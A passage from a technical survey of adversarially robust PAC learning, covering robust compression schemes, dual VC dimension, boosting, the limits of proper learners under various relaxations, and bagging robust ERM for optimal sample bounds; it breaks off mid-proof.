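Littlestone and Warmuth's proof that compression implies learning also works for robust risk, with hardly any changes. In the following lemma, k is the number of examples the scheme keeps, not the number of perturbations. Fix a rule that turns any ordered list of k examples into a classifier, and draw n examples from P. With probability at least 1 - δ, every classifier that the rule builds from k of these examples, and that makes no robust errors on the sample, has robust risk at most

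(k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n - k).

To prove this, choose k positions in the sample before looking at the data, for example the 3rd, 8th and 20th. The examples in these positions determine a classifier. The remaining n - k examples had no influence on it, so they serve as a fresh test. If the classifier's robust risk is above ε, it gets each test example robustly right with probability below 1 - ε, and gets all of them right with probability below

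(1 - ε)^(n-k) ≤ e^(-ε(n-k)).

There are n^k ordered lists of k positions, counting those with repeats. So the probability that at least one list produces a classifier with robust risk above ε and no robust errors on the sample is at most n^k e^(-ε(n-k)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

Suppose a scheme keeps 50 of 10,000 examples and δ is 0.01. The bound is then (460.5 + 4.6) / 9,950, or about 4.7%. With 1,000 examples it would be 37%, and with 100,000 it would be 0.6%. Requiring more confidence raises the bound only slightly. For 10,000 examples, reducing δ to one in a million raises it to 4.8%.

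The proof uses only the fact that a classifier either makes a robust error on a given example or does not. It therefore works regardless of how many inputs U(x) contains and whether v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class, is finite. Uniform convergence requires the sample to be representative for every hypothesis in H, but this proof requires that only for the n^k classifiers that the rule can build.

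The lemma does not help when robust ERM runs on the whole sample, because the output may depend on all n examples. For the joined class from the last section, no rule can always rebuild a robustly correct member of the class from a bounded number of examples. If one could, the lemma would imply that the class has a proper learner, which it does not. A compression scheme for robust learning must therefore be able to produce classifiers outside H.

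### Subsamples and perturbed inputs

Montasser and colleagues modified Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme so that the classifier it rebuilds makes no robust errors on the sample. They began with the realizable setting. Their learner first runs robust ERM on every subsample of s examples, where s is a fixed multiple of d, and lists the resulting hypotheses. Robust ERM must break ties in a fixed way so that the same subsample always gives the same hypothesis. The final classifier is a vote among hypotheses on this list.

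In the six-ball example, suppose the sample contains the centres of balls 1, 2 and 3, and let s be 1, which is smaller than the proof requires. Robust ERM might return h_23 given only centre 1, h_13 given only centre 2, and h_12 given only centre 3. Each hypothesis is safe on the centre used to train it and fails on the other two.

The learner then inflates the sample by adding every perturbation of every training input, with the same label as the original. In the realizable setting, these labels never conflict. A classifier that labels the inflated sample correctly makes no robust errors on the original sample. This turns the robust problem into an ordinary one, but on a set of points that is usually infinite. In the example, the set is three entire balls.

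The next steps need a finite set, so the learner keeps only one point of each kind. Two perturbed inputs are of the same kind if they have the same correct label and every hypothesis on the list labels them alike. Any vote among these hypotheses will then label them alike too, so one of them is enough. In the example, the three balls contain only four kinds of points. The private points of h_12, h_13 and h_23 form three kinds, and the points that all three hypotheses label +1 form the fourth.

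### The dual VC dimension

When s is 2, 100 examples give a list of 4,950 hypotheses, which could in principle distinguish 2^4950 kinds of points. A second dimension of the class limits the actual number.

A hypothesis class can be written as a table with a row for each hypothesis, a column for each input, and a label in every cell. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of columns on which every possible pattern of labels appears in some row. The dual VC dimension d* is the size of the largest set of rows on which every possible pattern appears in some column.

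For thresholds, d* is 1. If s < t, no input gets -1 from h_s and +1 from h_t, so no two thresholds produce all four label patterns. For halfspaces in the plane, d is 3 but d* is 2. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, one for each pattern, but three lines create at most seven regions, too few for the eight patterns.

The joined class of the last section has a larger dual dimension. Let A, B and C be hypotheses from three different blocks.

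| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point outside all the balls | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A private point of A | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| A private point of B | +1 | -1 | +1 |
| A private point of C | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| A centre in A's block | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| A centre in B's block | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| A centre in C's block | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| A centre in a fourth block | -1 | -1 | -1 |

All eight patterns occur, so d* is at least 3, although d is 1. It is exactly 3, because Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is at most 2^(d+1) - 1. Suppose that some 2^(d+1) hypotheses receive every pattern of labels. We can name each hypothesis with a different string of d + 1 binary digits. For each position in the string, some input gets +1 from exactly the hypotheses with a 1 in that position. These d + 1 inputs can then receive every combination of labels, so the class shatters them, which contradicts the definition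 of d.

For every d, there is a class whose d* reaches this limit. It has 2^(d+1) - 1 hypotheses and one input for each possible pattern of labels on them. There are too few hypotheses to shatter d + 1 inputs, so the VC dimension is d, but d* equals the number of hypotheses. When d is 10, d* is 2,047.

Many familiar classes have a much smaller d*. Moran and Yehudayoff point out that a halfspace labels an input by the sign of the inner product of the halfspace's vector and the input's vector. Swapping the two vectors does not change the inner product, so d* has the same upper bound as d. Montasser notes that d* is at most polynomial in d for feed-forward networks whose units output only 0 or 1.

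Sauer's lemma also applies to the table with rows and columns swapped. If d* is 1, a list of 4,950 hypotheses gives at most 4,951 patterns of labels, so there are at most 9,902 kinds of points once the correct label is included. In general, there are at most roughly n^(d d*) kinds. This number is enormous, but it is finite even when every U(x) is infinite.

### A weak hypothesis for every weighting

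Boosting combines moderately accurate classifiers into a vote that is right on every point of a finite set. To use it, the learner needs a moderately accurate hypothesis for every way of weighting the points. Montasser and colleagues show that the list always contains one with a weighted error below 1/3.

The weights define a probability distribution over the points. Learning from this distribution is an ordinary problem with no adversary, and some hypothesis in H labels all of its points correctly. The classical theory then guarantees a set of s points such that every hypothesis in H that fits them has weighted error below 1/3.

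The s points may all be perturbed inputs, but each lies in the perturbation set of some original example. The learner can collect these originals, of which there are at most s, and add others if needed to fill the subsample. Robust ERM on this subsample returns a hypothesis that is correct on the whole perturbation set of each example, and therefore on the s chosen points. The hypothesis therefore has weighted error below 1/3, and it is already on the list.

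The compressed set can therefore consist only of original examples, even though the errors to be corrected are at perturbed inputs. The rebuilding rule has access to U and uses robust ERM, so it can recover what it needs about a perturbed input from the original example. If the scheme had to keep perturbed inputs, there could be infinitely many possible lists of k points, and the lemma's count of n^k would no longer hold.

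In the example with three balls, each listed hypothesis is wrong on one of the four kinds of points. The weights of the three kinds where these errors occur add up to at most 1, so at least one hypothesis has a weighted error of at most 1/3. If the learner had counted robust errors on the original examples instead, h_23 would have failed on two of the three, which is worse than guessing and useless for boosting.

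### Boosting and thinning the vote

Montasser and colleagues use a version of boosting called α-Boost. Every point starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner finds a hypothesis with weighted error below 1/3, adds it to the vote, and reduces the weight of every point the hypothesis labels correctly by a fixed proportion, for example a fifth. Points that many hypotheses have mislabeled therefore count more in later rounds.

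A short calculation shows that this works. The correctly labelled points carry at least two thirds of the total weight, so in each round the total shrinks to at most

1/3 + 0.8 · 2/3 = 13/15

of its previous value. If there are Q points, the total after T rounds is at most Q(13/15)^T. A point that c of the T voters label correctly has weight 0.8^c, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

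c/T ≥ 0.64 - 4.5 (ln Q)/T.

Once T is large enough, at least 5/9 of the voters are right on every point. This takes fewer than 500 rounds for 10,000 points and fewer than 750 for a million.

The vote now makes no robust errors on the sample, and the rule can rebuild it from sT original examples. The lemma already gives a bound on its robust risk. But T grows with the logarithm of Q, and so with n, which makes the compressed set of order d² d* log n. (If every U(x) is finite, Q is at most n times the number of perturbations. The logarithm of that product can then take the place of the bound through d*, and this is how Montasser and colleagues obtained their logarithmic dependence on the number of perturbations.)

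Moran and Yehudayoff's way to remove the dependence on n is to keep a small random selection of the voters. For any single input, the share of selected voters who are right will probably be close to the share among all T. But the selection has to be accurate for every input at once. The classical theory of uniform convergence guarantees this for a large enough selection if hypotheses and inputs swap roles, so that the voters are the sample. The relevant dimension is then d*, and an accuracy of ε at every input requires on the order of d*/ε² voters.

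An error ε slightly below 1/18 is enough here, because 5/9 - 1/18 = 1/2. A majority of the selected voters is then right on every point, however large T was. The constant is large, since 1/ε² is about 324. For a modest sample the thinned vote may be no smaller than the original, but its size no longer grows with n.

The learner outputs the majority vote of this selection. To rebuild this vote from the compressed set, the reconstruction rule divides the ordered list of examples into groups of s, runs robust ERM on each group, and takes the majority vote of the results. Moran and Yehudayoff stored the grouping as separate side information. The robust lemma doesn't need to, because the order of the list determines the grouping and the factor n^k already counts the orders.

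### How many examples are enough

The vote has on the order of d* members, and each of them needs on the order of d examples, so k is of order d d*. Putting this into the lemma gives a sufficient sample size of order

(d d* log(d d*/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

in the realizable setting. Since d* is finite whenever d is, a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning with any perturbation map. This includes maps with infinite perturbation sets, and it includes the class for which proper learning is impossible.

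The bound can be much larger than the one for ordinary learning. For a class with d = 10, the product d d* may be as high as 20,470, so the number of examples may grow exponentially with d. But for halfspaces, the product is at most of order d². The factor d* appears because the compression must store examples for every voter. In 2026, Montasser obtained a bound linear in d by analysing votes without compression, as did *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*.

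Robust learning does not always require a finite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues give the example of the class of all classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, with an adversary who can replace any input with any other. This class has infinite VC dimension, but a classifier that uses both labels fails on every example, so only the two constant classifiers can do well. In the realizable setting, one example is enough to choose between them. A guarantee that holds for every perturbation map does require a finite VC dimension, because one possible map is U(x) = {x}, which gives ordinary learning.

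The method also extends to problems with more than two labels. Montasser and colleagues state that essentially the same proofs work with d replaced by the graph dimension, a version of the VC dimension for many labels.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

Every step so far relied on some hypothesis being robustly correct on the whole sample. In the agnostic setting there may be no such hypothesis, so Montasser and colleagues reduce the agnostic problem to the realizable one. They use an argument that David, Moran and Yehudayoff used for ordinary learning in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (2016).

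The learner runs robust ERM once on the whole sample and sets aside the examples on which the resulting hypothesis fails. The remaining examples form the largest subset that any hypothesis in H can classify correctly under every allowed perturbation. If the sample has 10,000 examples and the best hypothesis fails on 800 of them, the learner keeps 9,200, and the problem is realizable on these.

The learner now needs a vote that is robustly correct on all the examples it kept. It builds this vote from classifiers produced by the realizable learner, which only has to achieve a robust risk of at most 1/3 with a failure probability of at most 1/3. Let n₀ be the number of examples this takes. For any weighting of the kept examples, there is some list of n₀ of them from which the realizable learner produces a classifier with weighted robust error of at most 1/3. Because these classifiers are already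 robust, boosting can work with whole examples instead of perturbed inputs. After a number of rounds proportional to log n, the majority vote is robustly correct on all 9,200 kept examples. It may fail on any of the other 800, so its robust error on the sample is at most 8%, which is the best that any hypothesis in H achieves.

This final classifier is a vote among votes, and the learner can rebuild it from a number of examples of order n₀ log n. The compression lemma needs a small change, because the classifier may now make some errors on the sample. Instead of the probability of passing every test, the proof bounds the gap between the error rate on the test examples and the true robust risk. That gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ε² replaces ε in the denominator. The sufficient sample size is of order

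(n₀ log²(n₀/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where n₀ is of order d d* log(d d*).

Setting the failures aside works because a hypothesis is either entirely right or entirely wrong on each example, whether the errors counted are robust or ordinary. This approach can fail when the loss takes three values, and *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* gives examples of classes that have a compression scheme but no agnostic compression scheme. The reduction doesn't depend on how the realizable learner works, so Montasser could reuse it in 2026 with a different learner.

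### The cost of the computation

The 2019 learner is far too slow to use. Even if a black box performed robust ERM instantly, the learner would have to call it once for each subsample, which Montasser and colleagues estimate at about n^d times. A sample of 1,000 examples has about 2.6 × 10^23 subsamples of size 10.

The boosting stage can be worse, because the learner has to store and update a weight for every kind of perturbed input, which takes time and memory of order n^(d d*). For 1,000 examples and a class with d = 3 and d* = 15, that is 10^135. Halfspaces in the plane also have d = 3, but their d* is 2, so the figure is 10^18. The rounds of boosting also can't simply be divided among more processors, because the weights in each round depend on the voters chosen in earlier rounds.

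## Whether weaker demands bring proper learners back (2020 to 2026)

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the 2019 learner because it can output a predictor outside the class, but that learner is far too slow to run. Robust ERM is simpler and closer to how engineers train networks, so several groups tried to make proper learning work by changing the problem. Some gave the learner more information about the data, and others lowered the standard it has to meet.

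### Knowing where the inputs come from

A proper learner fails on the hard problems of 2019 because it is not given the full set of centres that P uses. If it were, it could choose the hypothesis that is safe on all of them.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that knowledge of this kind is enough for every class of finite VC dimension in the realizable setting. They define the margin area of a hypothesis h as the set of inputs x for which some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x). They assume that U(x) always contains x, so h fails on (x, y) exactly when it mislabels x or x lies in the margin area. Their learner can query a margin oracle, which returns the exact probability of the margin area of any h in H.

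The learner draws as many labelled examples as ordinary learning requires and keeps every hypothesis that fits them. By the classical theory, with high probability all of these have ordinary error at most ε. The learner then discards each hypothesis whose margin area has positive probability. The perfect hypothesis remains after both steps, and every remaining hypothesis has robust risk at most ε.

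Raman, Subedi and Tewari report in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that Attias, Hanneke and Mansour proved in 2022 that a proper learner only has to know the support of the input distribution, roughly the set of inputs that can occur. When each of these inputs has positive probability, this follows from the argument above. Before seeing any labels, the learner can discard every hypothesis whose margin area contains a possible input. The robust risk of each remaining hypothesis equals its ordinary error, so ordinary ERM can choose among them.

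A large pile of unlabelled examples is not a substitute for this knowledge. In the 2019 problems a learner could write the label +1 on each of them itself, so the lower bound for labelled examples applies to unlabelled ones too. A sample gives a good estimate of the margin area of any single hypothesis, but the learner needs good estimates for all hypotheses at once. It gets them if the margin areas, viewed as a class of sets, have finite VC dimension. In that case Ashtiani and colleagues showed that robust ERM works even in the agnostic setting, with a sample of order

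(D log D + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where D is the sum of d and the VC dimension of the margin areas. They believe that most natural combinations of class and attack meet this condition, as halfspaces do.

Without that condition, the agnostic setting is harder. A hypothesis's error rate and the probability of its margin area do not determine its robust risk, because the error set and the margin area can overlap to different degrees. Ashtiani and colleagues give an example with seven inputs and two hypotheses, each with an error rate of 1/3 and a margin area of probability 1/3. For one hypothesis, the two sets coincide up to probability zero, so its robust risk is 1/3. For the other, they overlap only partly, and its robust risk is 1/2. Under a second distribution, the hypotheses swap robust risks, but their error rates and margin probabilities stay the same.

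That example has only seven inputs, so a modest labelled sample would settle it. The 2019 class gives an agnostic problem where labels don't help enough. Take a block of size m and let P, which the learner knows, be uniform over all 3m centres. An unknown set of m centres has the label -1 and the others have +1. Every hypothesis in the block fails on the m negative centres. The best one has all its private points in the balls around those centres, so it fails nowhere else and has robust risk 1/3.

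Suppose the learner sees m/2 examples. These reveal at most m/2 negative centres, but any hypothesis it outputs has private points in m balls. The learner has not seen a -1 in at least m/2 of these balls, and an unseen centre is negative with probability at most m/(3m - m/2) = 2/5. On average, at least 3m/10 of the balls with private points therefore have positive centres, which adds at least 1/10 to the robust risk. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough for a proper learner in the agnostic setting, even if it is given the full input distribution. The constant classifier "always +1" has robust risk 1/3 here without any data.

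### Robustness to most perturbations

A private point is a single point in a ball, so an adversary who picked perturbations at random would never find it. In 2022 Robey and co-workers proposed a loss for such an adversary, under which a hypothesis fails on (x, y) only if it mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations of x, for example more than 10% of the volume of a ball.

Under this change, the 2019 class no longer defeats proper learners, because its private points have no volume. But Raman and colleagues rebuilt the class so that proper learning fails again for every 0 ≤ ρ < 1. Each ball now has a common region that fills exactly a fraction ρ of its volume, and every hypothesis labels that region -1. They also enlarged each private point to a small private region. A hypothesis whose string has a 0 for a ball mislabels only the common region, which the new loss allows. If the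 string has a 1, the hypothesis also mislabels a private region, so the mislabeled fraction exceeds ρ.

In the six-ball example with ρ = 10%, each private region could fill 1% of its ball. The hypothesis h_34 would then mislabel 11% of each of balls 3 and 4 and 10% of each of the other four, so it would fail on the same balls as before. The VC dimension is still at most 1, because the private regions behave as the private points did and no shattered set can contain a point from a common region, where all hypotheses agree.

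The rest of the proof follows the 2019 proof, including its counting argument and its lower bound on a proper learner's risk. When Raman and colleagues join the blocks, they add one more region to every ball, so that hypotheses from other blocks exceed the limit there too.

The proof works because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at ρ. A difference of 1% in volume, or of any smaller amount, decides whether a hypothesis fails. Raman and colleagues showed that proper learning becomes possible if the rival hypothesis has to meet a stricter limit ρ* < ρ. The learner's hypothesis may mislabel up to a fraction ρ of the perturbations, but they compare its risk with the lowest risk in H at the limit ρ*. The learner is ERM for the stricter loss, and a sufficient sample size is of order

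(d log(1/((ρ - ρ*)ε)) / (ρ - ρ*)² + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The proof places a third loss between the other two. It is 0 if h mislabels at most a fraction ρ* of the perturbations, 1 if h mislabels at least ρ, and rises linearly in between. For one fixed shift of all the inputs, counting the mislabelled ones is an ordinary learning problem, so the classical theory gives uniform convergence. The fraction of mislabelled perturbations is an average over such shifts, so it also converges uniformly. The linear rise multiplies any remaining discrepancy by at most 1/(ρ - ρ*). The intermediate loss therefore has uniform convergence, even though the other two losses may not. The learner's risk at the limit ρ is at most its intermediate risk, which is close to its intermediate loss on the sample. That sample loss is at most the strict loss on the sample, which ERM minimizes.

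This guarantee can be trivial. In the rebuilt class, every hypothesis mislabels at least a fraction ρ of every ball, so under any stricter limit every hypothesis fails at every point. The best hypothesis in the class then has risk 1, and any learner does at least as well.

The guarantee is more informative when some hypothesis is robust to every perturbation. Setting ρ* = 0 in the proof gives a result about plain robust ERM. Raman and colleagues compare its risk at the limit ρ with the lowest fully robust risk in H, and the number of examples needed is linear in d and grows roughly as 1/ρ². The bound holds for any fixed way of drawing the random perturbations, which robust ERM doesn't need to know. So on the hard problems of 2019, robust ERM finds a hypothesis that is right on nearly all perturbations of nearly all inputs, but an adversary who searches for the remaining errors can still exploit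 them.

Another option is to use a loss without a jump. Raman and colleagues proved that ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension, without weakening the benchmark it is compared against, if the loss is a smooth enough function of the fraction of mislabelled perturbations, or that fraction itself. Minimizing the fraction itself amounts to data augmentation, in which engineers train on randomly perturbed copies of the inputs.

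### A rival that faces larger perturbations

Tolerance keeps the worst-case adversary and handicaps the rival in another way. Let U⁺ be a second perturbation map whose sets contain those of U. The learner has to output a classifier whose robust risk against U is at most

(the lowest robust risk in H against U⁺) + ε.

Usually U(x) is a ball of radius r and U⁺(x) a ball of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance. If r is 8 brightness levels and γ is 1/4, the learner has to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, and the predictor it is compared with has to withstand changes of up to 10. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) argue in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* that users lose little by this, because they seldom have a reason to prefer radius r to a slightly different one.

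Tolerance helps a proper learner if its hypotheses have no isolated errors. According to *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Bhattacharjee and co-workers proved in 2023 that a version of robust ERM then works, under geometric conditions on the class and the perturbations. Raman and colleagues prove a similar result. They require that whenever a hypothesis h gives a label to a perturbation in the smaller set, it gives the same label to a ball of perturbations around or near it, and that this ball fits inside the larger set. Every mislabelled point then comes with a mislabelled ball, and a fine enough finite grid of test points has a point in every such ball. This reduces the problem to one with finitely many perturbations, which robust ERM can solve. Halfspaces meet the condition because, if a point is on the wrong side of the flat boundary, there is a ball on the side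 of the point away from the boundary that touches the point and lies entirely on the wrong side.

For classes with isolated errors, Ashtiani and colleagues add a second step to robust ERM. Their learner first runs robust ERM against the larger sets U⁺(x) to obtain a hypothesis h in H. It then smooths h by giving each input z the majority label that h assigns to the points in a ball of radius γr around z. On the 2019 class, the private points have no volume, so smoothing turns any hypothesis that robust ERM returns into the constant classifier "always +1".

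For a general class in p dimensions, suppose the smoothed classifier mislabels some z in U(x). Then h mislabels at least half of the small ball around z. By the triangle inequality, this ball lies inside U⁺(x), and it fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of it. So h mislabels a region of U⁺(x) whose volume has a fixed lower bound. Because H has finite VC dimension, one can choose a finite set of points in U⁺(x) that meets every region of that size on which some hypothesis in H gives a constant label. It is enough, then, for h to be right on this finite set. In the realizable setting, where some hypothesis has zero robust risk against U⁺, the earlier bound for finitely many perturbations gives a sufficient sample size of order

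(d (log d + p log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

up to further logarithmic factors. The finite sets appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to construct them.

For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and γ = 1/4, the term p log₂(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,100. The bound no longer depends on the number of perturbations, but it grows with the number of pixels and is still very large. For the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues use a grid instead. Robust ERM checks only the grid points in each U⁺(x), and the final classifier gives every input the label of its nearest grid point. This requires on the order of d p (log(1 + 1/γ) + log p) / ε² examples, again up to logarithmic factors.

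They call both learners "almost proper" because each outputs a slightly altered member of H. They showed that the alteration is necessary by constructing, for balls in any number of dimensions, a class of VC dimension 1 that no fully proper learner can learn with tolerance, even when a hypothesis in H has zero robust risk against the larger perturbations.

The construction is again the 2019 one with different private points. The centres are so far apart that even the larger balls do not overlap. In each ball where a hypothesis is to fail, it has an infinite sequence of private points that approach the centre. Every hypothesis has its own prime number, and the distances from the centre are r divided by the powers of that prime. For r = 1 and the prime 3, they are 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. Powers of different primes never coincide, so the points remain private. A hypothesis with such a sequence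 in a ball fails on its centre at every radius, however small, and a hypothesis without one is safe even at the larger radius. The learner and its rival therefore face the same problem as without tolerance, and the counting argument from 2019 applies. (To join the blocks into one class, one again has to make each hypothesis fail on the centres of all the other blocks.)

### Predicting real numbers

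Smoothing and voting both take the learner outside H. If hypotheses may output any real number, a learner can average them and stay inside the class, provided the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Raman and colleagues credit Attias and Hanneke with a proof, published in 2023, that convex classes are properly learnable under attack. The result must require some limit on the size of the class, because the class of all functions is also convex and cannot be learned from a finite sample.

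Suppose the labels in the six-ball class are the numbers +1 and -1, and the loss on (x, y) is the largest value of |h(z) - y| over z in U(x). Each of the 15 hypotheses has a loss of 2 on the two balls where it fails. Their average equals 13/15 at every private point, where one hypothesis outputs -1 and the other 14 output +1, and equals +1 everywhere else. The average therefore has a loss of at most 2/15 on every positive example. A proper learner could output it if the class contained all weighted averages of the 15 hypotheses.

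Without the averages, the class isn't convex, and proper learners can fail again. On the hard problems of 2019, the new loss is 2 exactly when the hypothesis fails and 0 otherwise, so the lower bound for proper learners still applies. The joined class of VC dimension 1, treated as a real-valued class, therefore also needs an improper learner. Averaging also doesn't make binary robust learning proper, because a binary classifier has to turn the average back into a label. The sign of an average of hypotheses is their weighted majority vote, which may not be in H.

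### Corrupted training data

Proper learners can also fall short when an adversary attacks the training data but not the test inputs. In the malicious noise model, the adversary can replace each training example, with probability η, by anything. But if the learner must output a deterministic classifier, the lowest error it can guarantee is about η/(1 - η). ERM achieves this, so proper learning is as good as any other kind in that case.

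Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that a learner whose classifier may choose its labels at random can guarantee half that error, plus ε, from a sample of order d/ε². The learner outputs a random choice among majority votes, each over at most seven hypotheses in H. A randomized classifier is naturally called "proper" if it chooses at random among members of H itself, but such classifiers cannot always reach this error, even when d is 1.

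The example uses k inputs and k hypotheses, and each hypothesis labels a different input +1 and the rest -1. Suppose the true hypothesis labels input i +1, P is uniform over the other k - 1 inputs, and η is 1/k. Whenever the adversary can replace an example, it inserts input i labeled -1. The training data are then uniform over all k inputs and always labeled -1, whatever i is, so the learner cannot identify i from any amount of data.

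A mixture of the k hypotheses has to give some i a weight of at most 1/k. If this i is the true one, every other hypothesis in the mixture is wrong on exactly one of the k - 1 inputs that P uses. The expected error is therefore at least

(1 - 1/k) / (k - 1) = 1/k = η.

For k = 10 this is 10%, whereas Blanc's learner can get arbitrarily close to 5.6%. The classifier that always answers -1 makes no errors on these problems but is not in the class. As in the six-ball example, it is the majority vote of any three distinct hypotheses.

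Restricting the learner to the class does much less harm here than under test-time attacks. Ordinary ERM is proper and guarantees an error of at most twice the optimum, so the restriction raises the error by at most a constant factor. However, more data cannot reduce this increase, whereas robust ERM succeeds on each of the hard distributions from 2019 once the sample is large enough.

| Setting | Can a proper learner succeed for every class of finite VC dimension? | Reason |
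|---|---|---|
| Known input distribution, realizable | Yes | The learner can discard every hypothesis that is vulnerable at inputs that occur |
| Known input distribution, agnostic | No | The learner also has to know which inputs are negative |
| At most a fraction ρ of perturbations mislabelled | No | Small private regions can take a hypothesis just over the limit |
| The same, with a stricter limit for the rival | Yes | A loss between the two limits has uniform convergence |
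| Tolerance | No, but robust ERM works under geometric conditions and smoothing works in general | Private points can lie arbitrarily close to the centres |
| Real-valued prediction | Yes for convex classes of limited size, but not for all others | Averages of hypotheses stay in a convex class |
| Corrupted training data, randomized classifiers | Not with optimal error | Every mixture of hypotheses keeps some of their errors, and a majority vote can remove them |

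## Bagging robust ERMs and the number of examples needed (2019 to 2026)

The 2019 learner has a sample bound of order d d*, which for some classes is exponential in d. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples only linear in d. The 2019 lower bound for robust learning was also at most linear in d, so nobody knew whether robust learning really needed more examples.

Two preprints from August and September 2026 settled the question by showing that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Both combine robust ERMs trained on random subsamples by voting, and replace compression with a direct count of the vote's errors on unseen examples.

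### A graph of datasets, and bagging without an adversary

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, constructed a learner that is near-optimal for every class and every perturbation map. It uses a graph with one vertex for every dataset of n examples that some hypothesis in H labels robustly. An edge joins two datasets if they differ in one example, and the two versions of that example have opposite labels and share a perturbation z. A learner given the other n - 1 examples and asked to label z will be wrong for one of the two datasets, so choosing a direction for every edge amounts to fixing the learner's answers in advance. A dataset's leave-one-out error is the number of examples misclassified when each is tested on the classifier trained without it. This error is at most the number of examples in the dataset that have an outgoing edge. The learner chooses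 directions that minimize the largest such number over all datasets. With 2n - 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times what any learner can guarantee with n. The graph also gives a complexity measure that is finite exactly when the class is robustly learnable, but the only general bound on it was again of order d d*, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that some choice of directions always leaves every dataset with at most order d examples that have outgoing edges.

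The other precursor concerns learning without an adversary, where voting also reduces the number of examples needed. In the realizable setting, ERM needs on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and for some classes so does every proper learner. In 2016 Hanneke removed the factor log(1/ε) with a majority vote of ERMs trained on about n^0.79 carefully constructed overlapping subsamples. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced as a practical heuristic in 1996, does equally well. Bagging draws each subsample at random from the training examples, with replacement, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. About 18 ln(2n/δ) subsamples are enough. For 60,000 examples and δ = 1%, that is 294 subsamples, compared with roughly 6,100 for Hanneke's method.

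### Exchanging the order

Montasser showed in August 2026 that bagging also works against an adversary if robust ERM takes the place of ERM. Let f_S be the hypothesis that robust ERM returns for a random sample S of n examples, in the realizable setting. Its expected robust risk is

average over (x, y) of Pr over S [ some z in U(x) has f_S(z) ≠ y ].

By the 2019 theorem, this need not become small as n grows. Montasser's proof studies a different quantity:

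average over (x, y) of max over z in U(x) of Pr over S [ f_S(z) ≠ y ].

The two expressions differ in what the adversary knows. In the first, it sees f_S and then picks a perturbation that fools that hypothesis. In the second, it must pick z before the learner draws its sample, so it needs a single z that fools many of the hypotheses robust ERM might return.

The six-ball class shows how far apart the two expressions can be. Let P be uniform over the centres of balls 1 to 4, and consider samples of two different centres. Suppose robust ERM always returns the hypothesis whose private points lie in the two balls of P that it has not seen, so it returns h_34 after seeing centres 1 and 2. Six hypotheses are then equally likely. Each ball has three hypotheses that fail on it (h_12, h_13 and h_14 for ball 1), so the first expression equals 1/2. But only one of the six misclassifies any given private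 point, so the second equals 1/6. On a block of size m, with m different centres in the sample, the first expression stays at 1/2 while the second falls to 1/C(2m, m), which is 1/184,756 for m = 10.

For a general class, Montasser's argument starts with an adversary that commits to one perturbation φ(x) for every input x. Labelling φ(x) correctly is then an ordinary learning problem, with VC dimension at most d. Robust ERM makes no errors on its sample, because it is correct on all of U(x) for each training example, so classical theory bounds its expected error by order (d/n) log(n/d). This holds for every φ, including the one that picks, at each x, the perturbation that fools the largest share of robust ERMs (or comes arbitrarily close, if no perturbation attains the maximum). The second expression is therefore small for every class of finite VC dimension. The argument does not work for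 the first expression, because the most damaging z there changes with S.

To remove the logarithm, Montasser uses a recent result about the square of the share of hypotheses that are wrong, which he credits to Aden-Ali and co-workers (2024) and to Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026). It implies that a random example has a perturbation that fools at least a fraction θ of the robust ERMs with probability at most

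c d / (θ² n),

where c is a constant.

This bound applies to robust ERMs trained on many fresh samples, but the learner has only one sample. Bagging therefore treats the n training examples as if they were the whole distribution and draws n - 1 times from them with replacement. Each example is missing from a subsample with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. A robust ERM can fail on a training example only if its subsample left that example out. Suppose we remove example i, train a robust ERM on every possible subsample of the remaining examples, and find that their majority vote fails on example i. Then at least half of them mislabel the same perturbation z of that example. Since at least 1/e of the subsamples of the full data omit example i, at least 1/(2e) of them, or about 18%, produce hypotheses that mislabel z. By the bound above with θ = 1/(2e), this can happen for at most a constant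 times d of the n examples.

### A proof by counting subsets

In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri reached the same conclusion using little more than Sauer's lemma. Their learner runs robust ERM on every subset of the n training examples and takes the majority vote of the 2^n results. They call the method binomial bagging because a randomly chosen subset contains each example with probability 1/2. Using every subset is infeasible for more than a few dozen examples, but a random sample of the subsets can be used instead.

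For any sample of n examples that some hypothesis in H labels robustly, let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails when it is built from the other n − 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that q is at most 60d, whatever n and U are.

For each of these q hard examples, let z_i be a perturbation in U(x_i) that the vote trained without example i mislabels. Let h_A be the robust ERM trained on a subset A of the full sample. The proof counts in two steps how often the hypotheses h_A mislabel the points z_i.

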